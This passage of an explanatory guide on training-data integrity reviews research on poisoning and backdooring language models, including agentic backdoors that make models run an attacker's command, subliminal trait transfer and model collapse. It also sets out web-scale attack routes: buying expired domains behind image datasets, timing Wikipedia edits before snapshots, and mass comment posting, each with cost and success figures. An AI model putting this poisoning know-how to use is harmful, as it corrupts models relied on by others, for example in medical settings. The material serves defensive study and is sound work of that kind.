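The experiments don't show that backdoors take about a sixth as much poisoned data as false claims, even though the figure is 0.00016% in the first study and 0.001% in the other two, because each study measured a different outcome. Souly and colleagues looked for the smallest number of documents that turned a model's output into gibberish. Graf and colleagues measured a change in probabilities, which could occur without changing the answer a user sees. The medical study measured harm in the answers. Its 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens in a dataset of 260 billion but 26,000 in a dataset the size of Graf and colleagues' smallest, so an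 attacker or a defender can't work out how many pages are involved from the percentage alone.

Attacks also differ in how much clean data counteracts the poison. Clean text almost never contains a well-chosen trigger, so it doesn't teach the model a different response to that trigger, whereas a claim about Boeing has to compete with everything else in the dataset about Boeing. False claims about a rarely discussed drug would therefore probably need fewer documents than false claims about aspirin, but none of these three experiments tested that directly.

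Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made the models run an attacker's command. They poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data for three further rounds of training.

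With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the finished model ran the command on 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the increase comes from model size. The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so the risk in a single attempt would be lower. A second type of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

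Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts with that second trigger. At 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, the model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. With twenty times as much poison, it did so on only 0.8%. There was one run at each level, so the exact figures mean little. Of 100 billion tokens, 0.0005% is 500,000, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a model with 13 billion parameters. A few hundred thousand poisoned tokens may therefore be enough to cause one behaviour but have almost no effect on another, particularly if the model is trained further before use.

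The two 2026 studies found seemingly conflicting effects of model size. Larger models lost more of their bias in Graf and colleagues' experiments but kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues'. One possible explanation is that instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including comparisons between companies, but does not train away its response to the trigger, which never appears in the tuning data. The studies also used different tests and training data, so this is a guess. Neither study tested models above 4 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues tested none above 13 billion. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this.

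### Outnumbering the poison

The NSA's guidance suggests adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. It adds that this works only during training and only if there are few poisoned samples. But if the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, mixing in more clean data should do little to help.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-3.5-turbo results that shows how little. With k poisoned examples in a set of n, the success rate was roughly

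success ≈ (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ)

On this curve, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The constants are rounded and give counts somewhat below the 50 to 90 that the researchers observed, and the researchers warn that other formulas could also fit. But the weak effect of dataset size does match their measurements.

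Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on poisoned examples meant to make them answer in German in a chosen situation. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had a 0% success rate, even with as many training steps as were used for the largest mixture of poisoned and clean examples. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone reached at most 4%, but mixing 2,500 poisoned examples with 97,500 clean ones reached 92% in one run.

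Those experiments also found a point at which dilution worked. With 100,000 clean examples and batches of 128, the backdoor disappeared when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. With 500 poisoned examples, more clean data lowered the success rate once the average batch held less than one of them, which happens when

128 × 500 / n < 1, or n > 64,000

This rule can't safely be applied to other systems. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo with a batch size of one, using 90 poisoned examples in 100,000. The backdoor still worked, even though more than 99.9% of the batches were clean.

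The order of the data makes more difference. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. The decline was much slower in pretraining. They trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original schedule, then on clean data for the remaining batches, about 1,000. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took more clean data than the last. Three other Pythia backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds, and the researchers could not explain why.

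Clean examples that directly oppose the planted behaviour are much more efficient. Souly and colleagues trained their German-speaking models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. The researchers knew which behaviour to remove, but a team that suspects poisoning usually doesn't.

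The hospital group could reasonably train on its least trusted data first and its best-checked data last, but this order doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be removed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three rounds of clean training. The group would also have to know that the added data are clean, because doubling the amount of web text it collects may also double the number of planted pages. The NSA mentions data augmentation, the creation of slightly altered copies of existing examples, as one way to get more data, but augmenting the whole dataset also copies any poisoned examples.

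### What reading a sample can find

If clean data can't reliably drown out the poison, the group could try to find it by reading. The sampling arithmetic for the pharmacy log applies here too, except that a reader may not recognise a bad document. If a dataset of N documents contains k bad ones, and someone reads m at random and recognises each bad one with probability r, the chance of finding at least one is about

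1 − (1 − rk/N)ᵐ

A dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of them are bad, a reader who recognizes every bad document (r = 1) and reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of finding at least one. To have a 95% chance, the reader would need to read about 3.1 million. At a minute each, that would take about 52,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work.

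Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that reading a random sample can help find corrupted examples. If 100 of 50,000 examples are bad, someone who reads 1,000 has about an 86% chance of finding at least one, and reading about 1,500 raises the chance to 95%. Finding one would justify checking everything else from the same contractor.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad example they read. Anyone would notice 400 random tokens in the middle of a document, whereas a plausible but wrong dose in a contractor's answer is much harder to spot. If the reviewer recognises only one in five of these errors, the 86% falls to about 33%. The hospital group would do better to have a pharmacist who recognises most of the errors read 1,000 answers than to have someone without medical training who recognises only one in five read 4,000.

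## Generating data with sensors, users and other models

There is often nothing to compare a new record with. If a thermometer in a medicine fridge reports 5 °C when the fridge is actually at 9 °C, there is no earlier copy of the reading to check against, and a hash would not reveal the error. Any check at this stage needs information from outside the record, such as a second measurement, a physical limit or knowledge of how the source works.

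### Sensors and instruments

A sensor reading should match the physical quantity within a known error and include its unit, the time it was taken and the identity of the device. A miscalibrated thermometer reads consistently high or low. A failed one may stop sending readings or keep repeating its last value, which is harder to notice. A software update can change the unit. An attacker can spoof the signal by sending false readings in the device's name or by warming the thermometer by hand.

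Plausibility limits reject values that cannot be right. Suppose the hospital group calculates some doses from body weight, and an update switches a ward's scales from kilograms to pounds. The records now list a 70 kg patient as 154. If the system accepts anything from 2 to 300 kg, the entry passes, and the calculated dose is 2.2 times what it should be. A limit on change between visits would catch this, but not for a new patient. Having the scales send the unit with every number is safer. A stuck sensor also passes a range check, because its last value was plausible, so the group should check that readings vary.

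Redundancy means measuring the same thing more than once. For example, a system might record the median (middle) reading of three thermometers in a fridge whose true temperature is 5.0 °C.

| Situation | Readings (°C) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 4.9, 5.1, 9.0 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Two wrong in the same direction | 4.9, 9.0, 9.2 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Two wrong in opposite directions | 1.0, 5.1, 9.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

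If one of three thermometers is wrong, the median always lies between the two correct readings, however large the error. But if two are wrong in the same direction, the median is one of the wrong readings. The working thermometer then looks faulty, and a system that automatically disables the outlier would disable it.

If each thermometer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong on a given day, the chance that at least two are wrong is

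3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one day in 3,400. But faults often have a common cause, such as calibration against the same bad reference. If such a fault has even a 0.1% chance of affecting all three, it is more than three times as likely as two independent failures. Adding more thermometers of the same model would barely help, whereas a different model with its own calibration might. The group should also store all three readings, because the median alone hides the disagreement that reveals a fault.

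In signed capture, the device signs each reading as it is taken, much as content credentials work for photographs. But if someone warms a thermometer by hand, it will still sign the false temperature.

*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in settings such as vehicles and industrial machinery. The largest group of methods was run-time monitoring, with 11 studies. Only three studies dealt with the integrity of training data or model updates. Fourteen considered noisy or wrong values, but only five considered the condition of the sensors. No study covered the whole life cycle, and none tested how operators respond when a system warns them about its data. Industrial practice may differ, because the review covers published research and its search terms favoured papers that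 mention trust.

The neglect of training data matters because a monitor can learn to treat a sensor fault as normal. If the fridge thermometer read two degrees high throughout the year of training data, the monitor's normal range is also two degrees too high, and the alarm may sound only when someone repairs the thermometer. Gopinath and colleagues inferred this pattern by combining studies, none of which followed a fault from start to finish. One of their sources showed the early part in a simulation of hydraulic monitoring, where gradually worsening sensors reduced a model's recall, the share of real faults it detected, from 91.1% to 78.3% over successive rounds of training.

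### Users' activity

A log of user activity should record who acted, what they chose and what the system showed them beforehand. Many logs leave out what the system showed, so analysts can't use them to separate people's preferences from the system's influence.

Suppose doctors choose between two equally safe drugs, and without any prompting 45% choose drug A. A model wrongly suggests A to everyone. If 40% of doctors accept whatever it suggests and the rest choose as before, A's share in the log becomes

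0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.67

Next year's model trains on this log, learns that most doctors prefer A and suggests A again. Every entry is accurate, but the log supports a false conclusion about what doctors prefer. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that such feedback loops can amplify a model's distortions.

Deleting every entry that matches the suggestion would leave only the choices of drug B, so it would not fix the log. The group could instead record each suggestion and withhold it in a random sample of cases. With 1,000 such cases, the estimate of doctors' own preference would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, small enough to tell 45% from 67%. Withholding suggestions is acceptable only where either choice is safe.

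User activity may also be manufactured. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) compares click farms, content farms and troll farms to long-term poisoning attacks, because they aim to mislead search engines and social networks. Google responded by ranking farmed articles lower, and DuckDuckGo removed them.

Counting people instead of events limits how much a few accounts can skew the data. Suppose the hospital group gives more weight in training to guidelines that staff open often. If 1,000 clinicians open one page once each and 20 fake accounts open another 500 times each, the second page gets ten times as many openings, but from only 20 accounts. Counting accounts works only if they are hard to create, so the group should tie each one to an employee. This doesn't stop real people who are paid to click, and ratings and feedback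 used for training have the same weakness.

### Models that train on model-written data

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or labelled. Some teams create it deliberately, and others unknowingly collect it from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

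The main requirement is to know which model wrote the data and how much data from other sources remains. Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when none remains:

1. Train a model on real data.
2. Have it write a new dataset of the same size.
3. Train the next model on that dataset alone.
4. Repeat with each new model's output.

Rare facts disappear first. Suppose one record in 10,000 mentions a particular drug interaction, and each dataset has 10,000 records. Even if the model reproduces every frequency perfectly, the chance that its first generated dataset never mentions the interaction is

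(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

Once the interaction is missing from a generated dataset, the next model assigns it a probability of zero, so it can't come back. The chance that it has vanished rises to about 53% by the second generated dataset and 63% by the third. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare events early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output becomes less varied until it barely resembles the original data.

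Random sampling is the main source of error, but the paper identifies two more. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to two distinct groups of patients. The training procedure may also settle on a poor fit, even with unlimited data.

The researchers tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round led to only minor degradation. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so beam search itself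 probably removed some rare material.

### The reply about accumulating data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that data on the internet isn't deleted after a model is trained. They pretrained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model's output either replaced the previous data or was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. Test error rose when the data was replaced but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

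Accumulating data also makes the dataset larger, so the researchers tried replacing the data with increasingly large synthetic sets instead. Error still rose, though more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore helps for reasons beyond dataset size.

They also proved the result for linear regression. When data accumulate, the new batch in round i is only 1/i of the total, so its random error shifts the model by 1/i as much. Errors add up as squares, which gives a total of

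1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error. Under replacement each round adds the full amount, so the total is n. The table works out these multiples and adds, for comparison, a model that receives the same amount of entirely real data.

| Models trained so far | Replace | Replace with larger synthetic sets | Accumulate | All real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
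| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Much of the dispute depends on which columns people compare. Accumulation looks safe compared with replacement because its error never exceeds 1.64. But ten batches of real data would have cut the error to a tenth, so the accumulated synthetic data add no information. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses this stricter comparison and defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of real data would give.

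*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents it. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure in models pretrained on the web, but they expect some rare data to disappear. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both papers, so *Position* is not an independent assessment of the accumulation result.

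### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Theoretical results have strengthened both sides. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, in linear regression, replacing old data with synthetic data makes the error diverge with probability one, and that accumulating data almost surely prevents this. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs artificial cases in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly even though data accumulate, because the models violate the smoothness assumptions behind the proofs that rule out collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulation brings no extra benefit if each synthetic batch is larger than the last. That condition matters when the AI-written share of the web is rising faster each year.

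A fixed share of fresh real data doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors kept accumulating in diffusion models, which are commonly used to generate images, when each round included 10% fresh data. Shumailov and colleagues saw mild degradation at 10%, so the safe share probably depends on the model and the task.

The effect of model size is unsettled. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that larger models amplify collapse. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models of up to 12 billion parameters with up to 50% synthetic data and found that larger models tolerated a higher share. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes large-scale evidence from practical pretraining as limited, and studies only a single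 round. This evidence falls well short of supporting warnings that models trained on web data will soon become useless.

For the hospital group, the more realistic danger is losing rare cases, which average error can hide. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with generated faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. A medical model might similarly lose an uncommon drug interaction. The group should keep its original records, test rare drugs separately and check whether the model's output becomes less varied. Mixing in known real data is feasible for pharmacy logs but much harder for web text. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume a team controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data or has labels.

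### Subliminal learning

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They started with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. They gave the teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything else and fine-tuned the student on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now tended to choose owls.

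According to Xie and Hu, the transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared starting parameters. The change that makes the teacher favour owls also slightly alters which numbers it produces. Training a student with the same starting parameters to imitate those numbers moves its parameters in a similar direction, which makes it more likely to favour owls too. If the student started with different parameters, the adjustment that reproduces the numbers need not affect its preference for owls.

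Content filters look for words or meanings, but the sequences contain no mention of owls and no code that a reader could decipher. The signal is in small shifts in probability, so a dataset can carry the trait even if no individual sequence is suspicious. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research that found the signal concentrated in a few places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) discarded the teacher's sequences, kept only how often each number came first, and drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. In small Pythia models, students trained on these random sequences still acquired 40–92% of the original preference. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, the figure was 5–36%.

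Tang and colleagues also showed that a shared base model is not strictly necessary. They compared student models with controls trained on numbers generated by an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
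| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases in the probability of naming the animal. Transfer between different models was usually weak, and the strongest cases in Pythia often needed so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. The preference spread more widely when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, passing in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

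How often this happens in ordinary training is disputed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. In one test, a student's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 22.0% with a much larger one. Removing the standard instruction that preceded every training example cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no transfer when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did find transfer this way in a much smaller model, so the effect doesn't require LoRA, but it does seem fragile.

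The simplest precaution is to generate data with a model from a different family than the one that will learn from it. This lowers the risk but does not remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of topics, as those in a general-purpose training set would. The hospital group could also train a second student as a control, using data from an unmodified teacher, and compare the two students' behaviour, though it would have to guess which behaviours to test.

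### Whether poison spreads through synthetic data

Suppose the hospital group uses a poisoned model to write practice questions. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary poison made up less than 0.1% of such a model's synthetic data, even when 40% of its training data was poisoned. The likely reason is that the prompts used to generate data rarely touch the subject of the attack. For example, a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase is unlikely to appear if no prompt contains that phrase.

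The researchers concluded that later models are unlikely to be affected, but a low percentage can still amount to many documents. A million synthetic documents poisoned at a rate of 0.1% would include 1,000 poisoned ones, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to plant a simple backdoor. The true rate may be far lower, and copies may have lost the trigger, but a defender needs to know the number of surviving examples as well as their share. An attacker can also design poison to spread through synthetic data, which ordinary poison does not do. The paper's title refers to an attack of this kind.

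Counting visibly poisoned examples also can't detect subliminal transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that backdoors can pass from teacher to student this way, so a dataset with no poisoned text could still transmit a backdoor, particularly between copies of the same base model. Reading the practice questions would not reveal it. When the group generates the data, it has to record which model wrote the questions and what that model had trained on, because the text itself may not show this later.

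## Collecting data from the open web

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put corrupted examples into the training data themselves, but an outside attacker has to find a way to get them there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this with little money and no inside access. Both work because web pages change and the people who collect them often don't notice.

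### Buying the pages behind a dataset

The curators of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. Distributing the images would take too much storage and could raise privacy and copyright problems. One such list, LAION-5B, has about five billion entries that point to several hundred terabytes of images.

Split-view poisoning means changing the content behind a listed address after the curator saw it and before a user downloads it. It works like this:

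1. The curator visits a site, records an image's address and caption, and publishes the list.
2. The site's owner stops paying for the domain name, and it expires.
3. The attacker searches the list for expired domains and buys those that offer the most images per dollar.
4. The attacker puts different images at the old addresses.
5. Anyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's images with the original captions.

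The attacker can't edit the captions but can choose domains based on the captions of their pictures. Suppose the hospital group uses such a list to train a model that recognises tablets in photographs. If a closed pharmacy's domain hosted 1,000 pictures captioned as a 5 mg tablet, the domain's new owner could replace them all with pictures of the 50 mg tablet.

Carlini and colleagues priced this attack for ten datasets. They estimate in their text that $1,000 would buy control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each, although their table gives slightly lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%. For $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its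 images.

The attack only affects people who download the listed images after the purchase. To find out whether anyone was still doing so, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the incoming requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and little else. By this strict measure, they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

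They tested the effect on a model by altering local copies of LAION-400M. For each target word, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 captions containing the word, only 0.00025% of the dataset, and paired them all with the same unrelated picture. The trained model then mislabeled that picture for six of the ten words. With the same method, they made a safety filter classify harmless pictures as unsafe in about nine cases out of ten.

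The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, an older list of 3.3 million images, only one domain had both a new owner and altered images, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found no malicious domains in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with altered images, and their last copy dates from August 2022.

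### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning means changing a public page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot preserves the change even if an editor soon reverts it. Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and many training sets include it. It forbids crawlers from copying the live site and publishes snapshots for them instead.

Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit at a random time would probably be gone before the next snapshot. But when Carlini and colleagues studied the process, snapshots of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and programs copied the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when the programs would reach a particular article:

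tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the time the snapshot starts, tᵢ is the time the programs copy article i, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous snapshot. If the programs reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, they will probably reach it about nine hours into this one. Wikipedia doesn't publish when each article was copied, but the researchers could estimate it from which edits the snapshot included. In most cases, an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour.

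An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives editors time to revert it. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Under cautious assumptions about both risks, well-timed edits would get into the snapshot for an estimated 6.5% of articles.

This figure is better understood as the chance that one well-timed edit to one article succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison, which is how the NSA presents it. The estimate does not account for how quickly accounts would be blocked if they tried to edit every article. But it also assumes a single attempt per article, so someone targeting one drug's page could improve the odds by trying again. The researchers used only edit histories and changed no articles.

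Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots finish sooner and run more predictably. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Training sets for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. The maintainers of six (Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) then began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

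According to the researchers, LAION-400M's maintainers made the hash check optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Hashes also protect only users whose software checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes before the warning, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset included a check. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large lists released after the paper first appeared, had no hashes.

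Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem. In May 2025 the NSA still wrote that Wikipedia's snapshots were taken twice a month at known times. Its account was based on the 2023 research, so it is weak evidence about Wikimedia's current procedure.

### Posting comments on other people's pages

An attacker can also add text to sites that belong to someone else. Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability of a public comment, which is the chance that it ends up in a finished training set:

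P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with their own questions and answers, which averaged 38 words. A standard program for extracting web text kept 71.9% of these insertions. Of the pages that still contained the inserted text, 5.5% passed the filters from Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

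Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for a simple backdoor. To get that many into a training set, an attacker would have to try about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

The table shows where those attempts fail.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 190,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
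| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes a check for English text | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

A program could skip the pages without comments, so the attacker would only have to post about 6,500 times, which ordinary spam software could easily do.

The attack is harder than this calculation suggests, partly because many sites require an account. Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with comments and found that only 23% had forms open to anyone. If those pages pass the later stages at the same rate as the others, an attacker without accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages.

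The comments are also much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, at roughly 50 tokens compared with 1,680. Matching the total amount of poisoned text would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than 6 million attempts. Neither study tested whether 250 short comments are enough.

The 0.13% estimate is uncertain. In their introduction, Graf and colleagues give 0.15%, which would reduce the number of attempts to about 170,000. They simulated the attack and posted real comments only on their own test sites, so their estimate doesn't account for the moderators and spam filters that would block some comments. They also tested only one set of data filters, and another developer's could be stricter or looser. They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl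 to reach 0.13%.

The filters assess whole pages, so a false comment below a good article can get through. In one test, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. The researchers also had a language model revise comments over several rounds to help them pass, but this made no significant difference, perhaps because the rest of the page largely determines whether it passes.

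Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only 1.2% of documents kept a planted string of random characters, but 65.3% kept a planted claim that one company was better than another. Rewriting would therefore remove a backdoor that relies on gibberish much more often than it would remove a fluent false statement about a drug.

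Advertisements did not work as a way to get text into the training data. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before scripts load the advertisements. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots. When they then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that the crawler could not read, and no advertiser's text ended up in the page's own text.

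### Propaganda

Some organisations already publish text on the scale that such attacks require. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone seems to read the sites; one gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder.

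In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites were really meant for software. It called the practice "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of false stories to influence language models. The group inferred this purpose partly from how unpleasant the sites were for people to use. Its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent".

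The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a company under U.S., UK and EU sanctions. The plans included reference websites designed for developers to scrape into AI datasets. The plans show what the company hoped to do, but not whether it worked.

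Pravda's articles have reached the archives. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of a single monthly crawl, which has roughly 2 billion pages. It is far more than 250, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the articles cover many topics and don't all teach the same response to one trigger.

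To see whether a model had trained on propaganda, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, the opening of an article and had it continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed U.S. biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The close match is good evidence that the article was in the model's training data, but not that the model presents the claim as true when a user asks about it.

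The same test can't settle the question for Pravda, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data. Llama also failed to reproduce articles from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this to mean that archived pages don't always end up in a model's training data. That is probably right, since developers filter their data, but this test is weak evidence for it because models don't memorise everything they train on. Articles from some Chinese propaganda sites couldn't have reached a model through Common Crawl, because the sites load them with scripts and Common Crawl saved only empty pages.

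Reports that chatbots repeat Pravda's stories mostly concern text the chatbots look up while answering, rather than their training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as describing an attempt to infiltrate the chatbots' "retrieved data", but the article's headline refers to training data instead.

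Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. They criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure ones and counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

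Nearly all the Pravda citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mostly bad sources. They treat this as an alternative to grooming, but the two are compatible, because someone who floods the web with articles would expect the most influence on topics nobody else has written about. The study's sample is small, but it gives good reason to doubt that Pravda has had a broad influence on chatbots' answers.

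Later reports also concern the sources that chatbots cite, which provide little evidence about training. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a test by the German broadcaster NDR in which chatbots named Pravda as a source for 2 of 30 questions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported in July 2026 that chatbots were still citing sanctioned Russian media. None of this work isolates a change in a model's parameters caused by Pravda.

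### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data because they object to how AI companies collect it. Poison Fountain encourages website owners to feed corrupted text to AI crawlers. Artists use Nightshade, a program that changes pictures in ways people can barely see, to interfere with what models learn from them.

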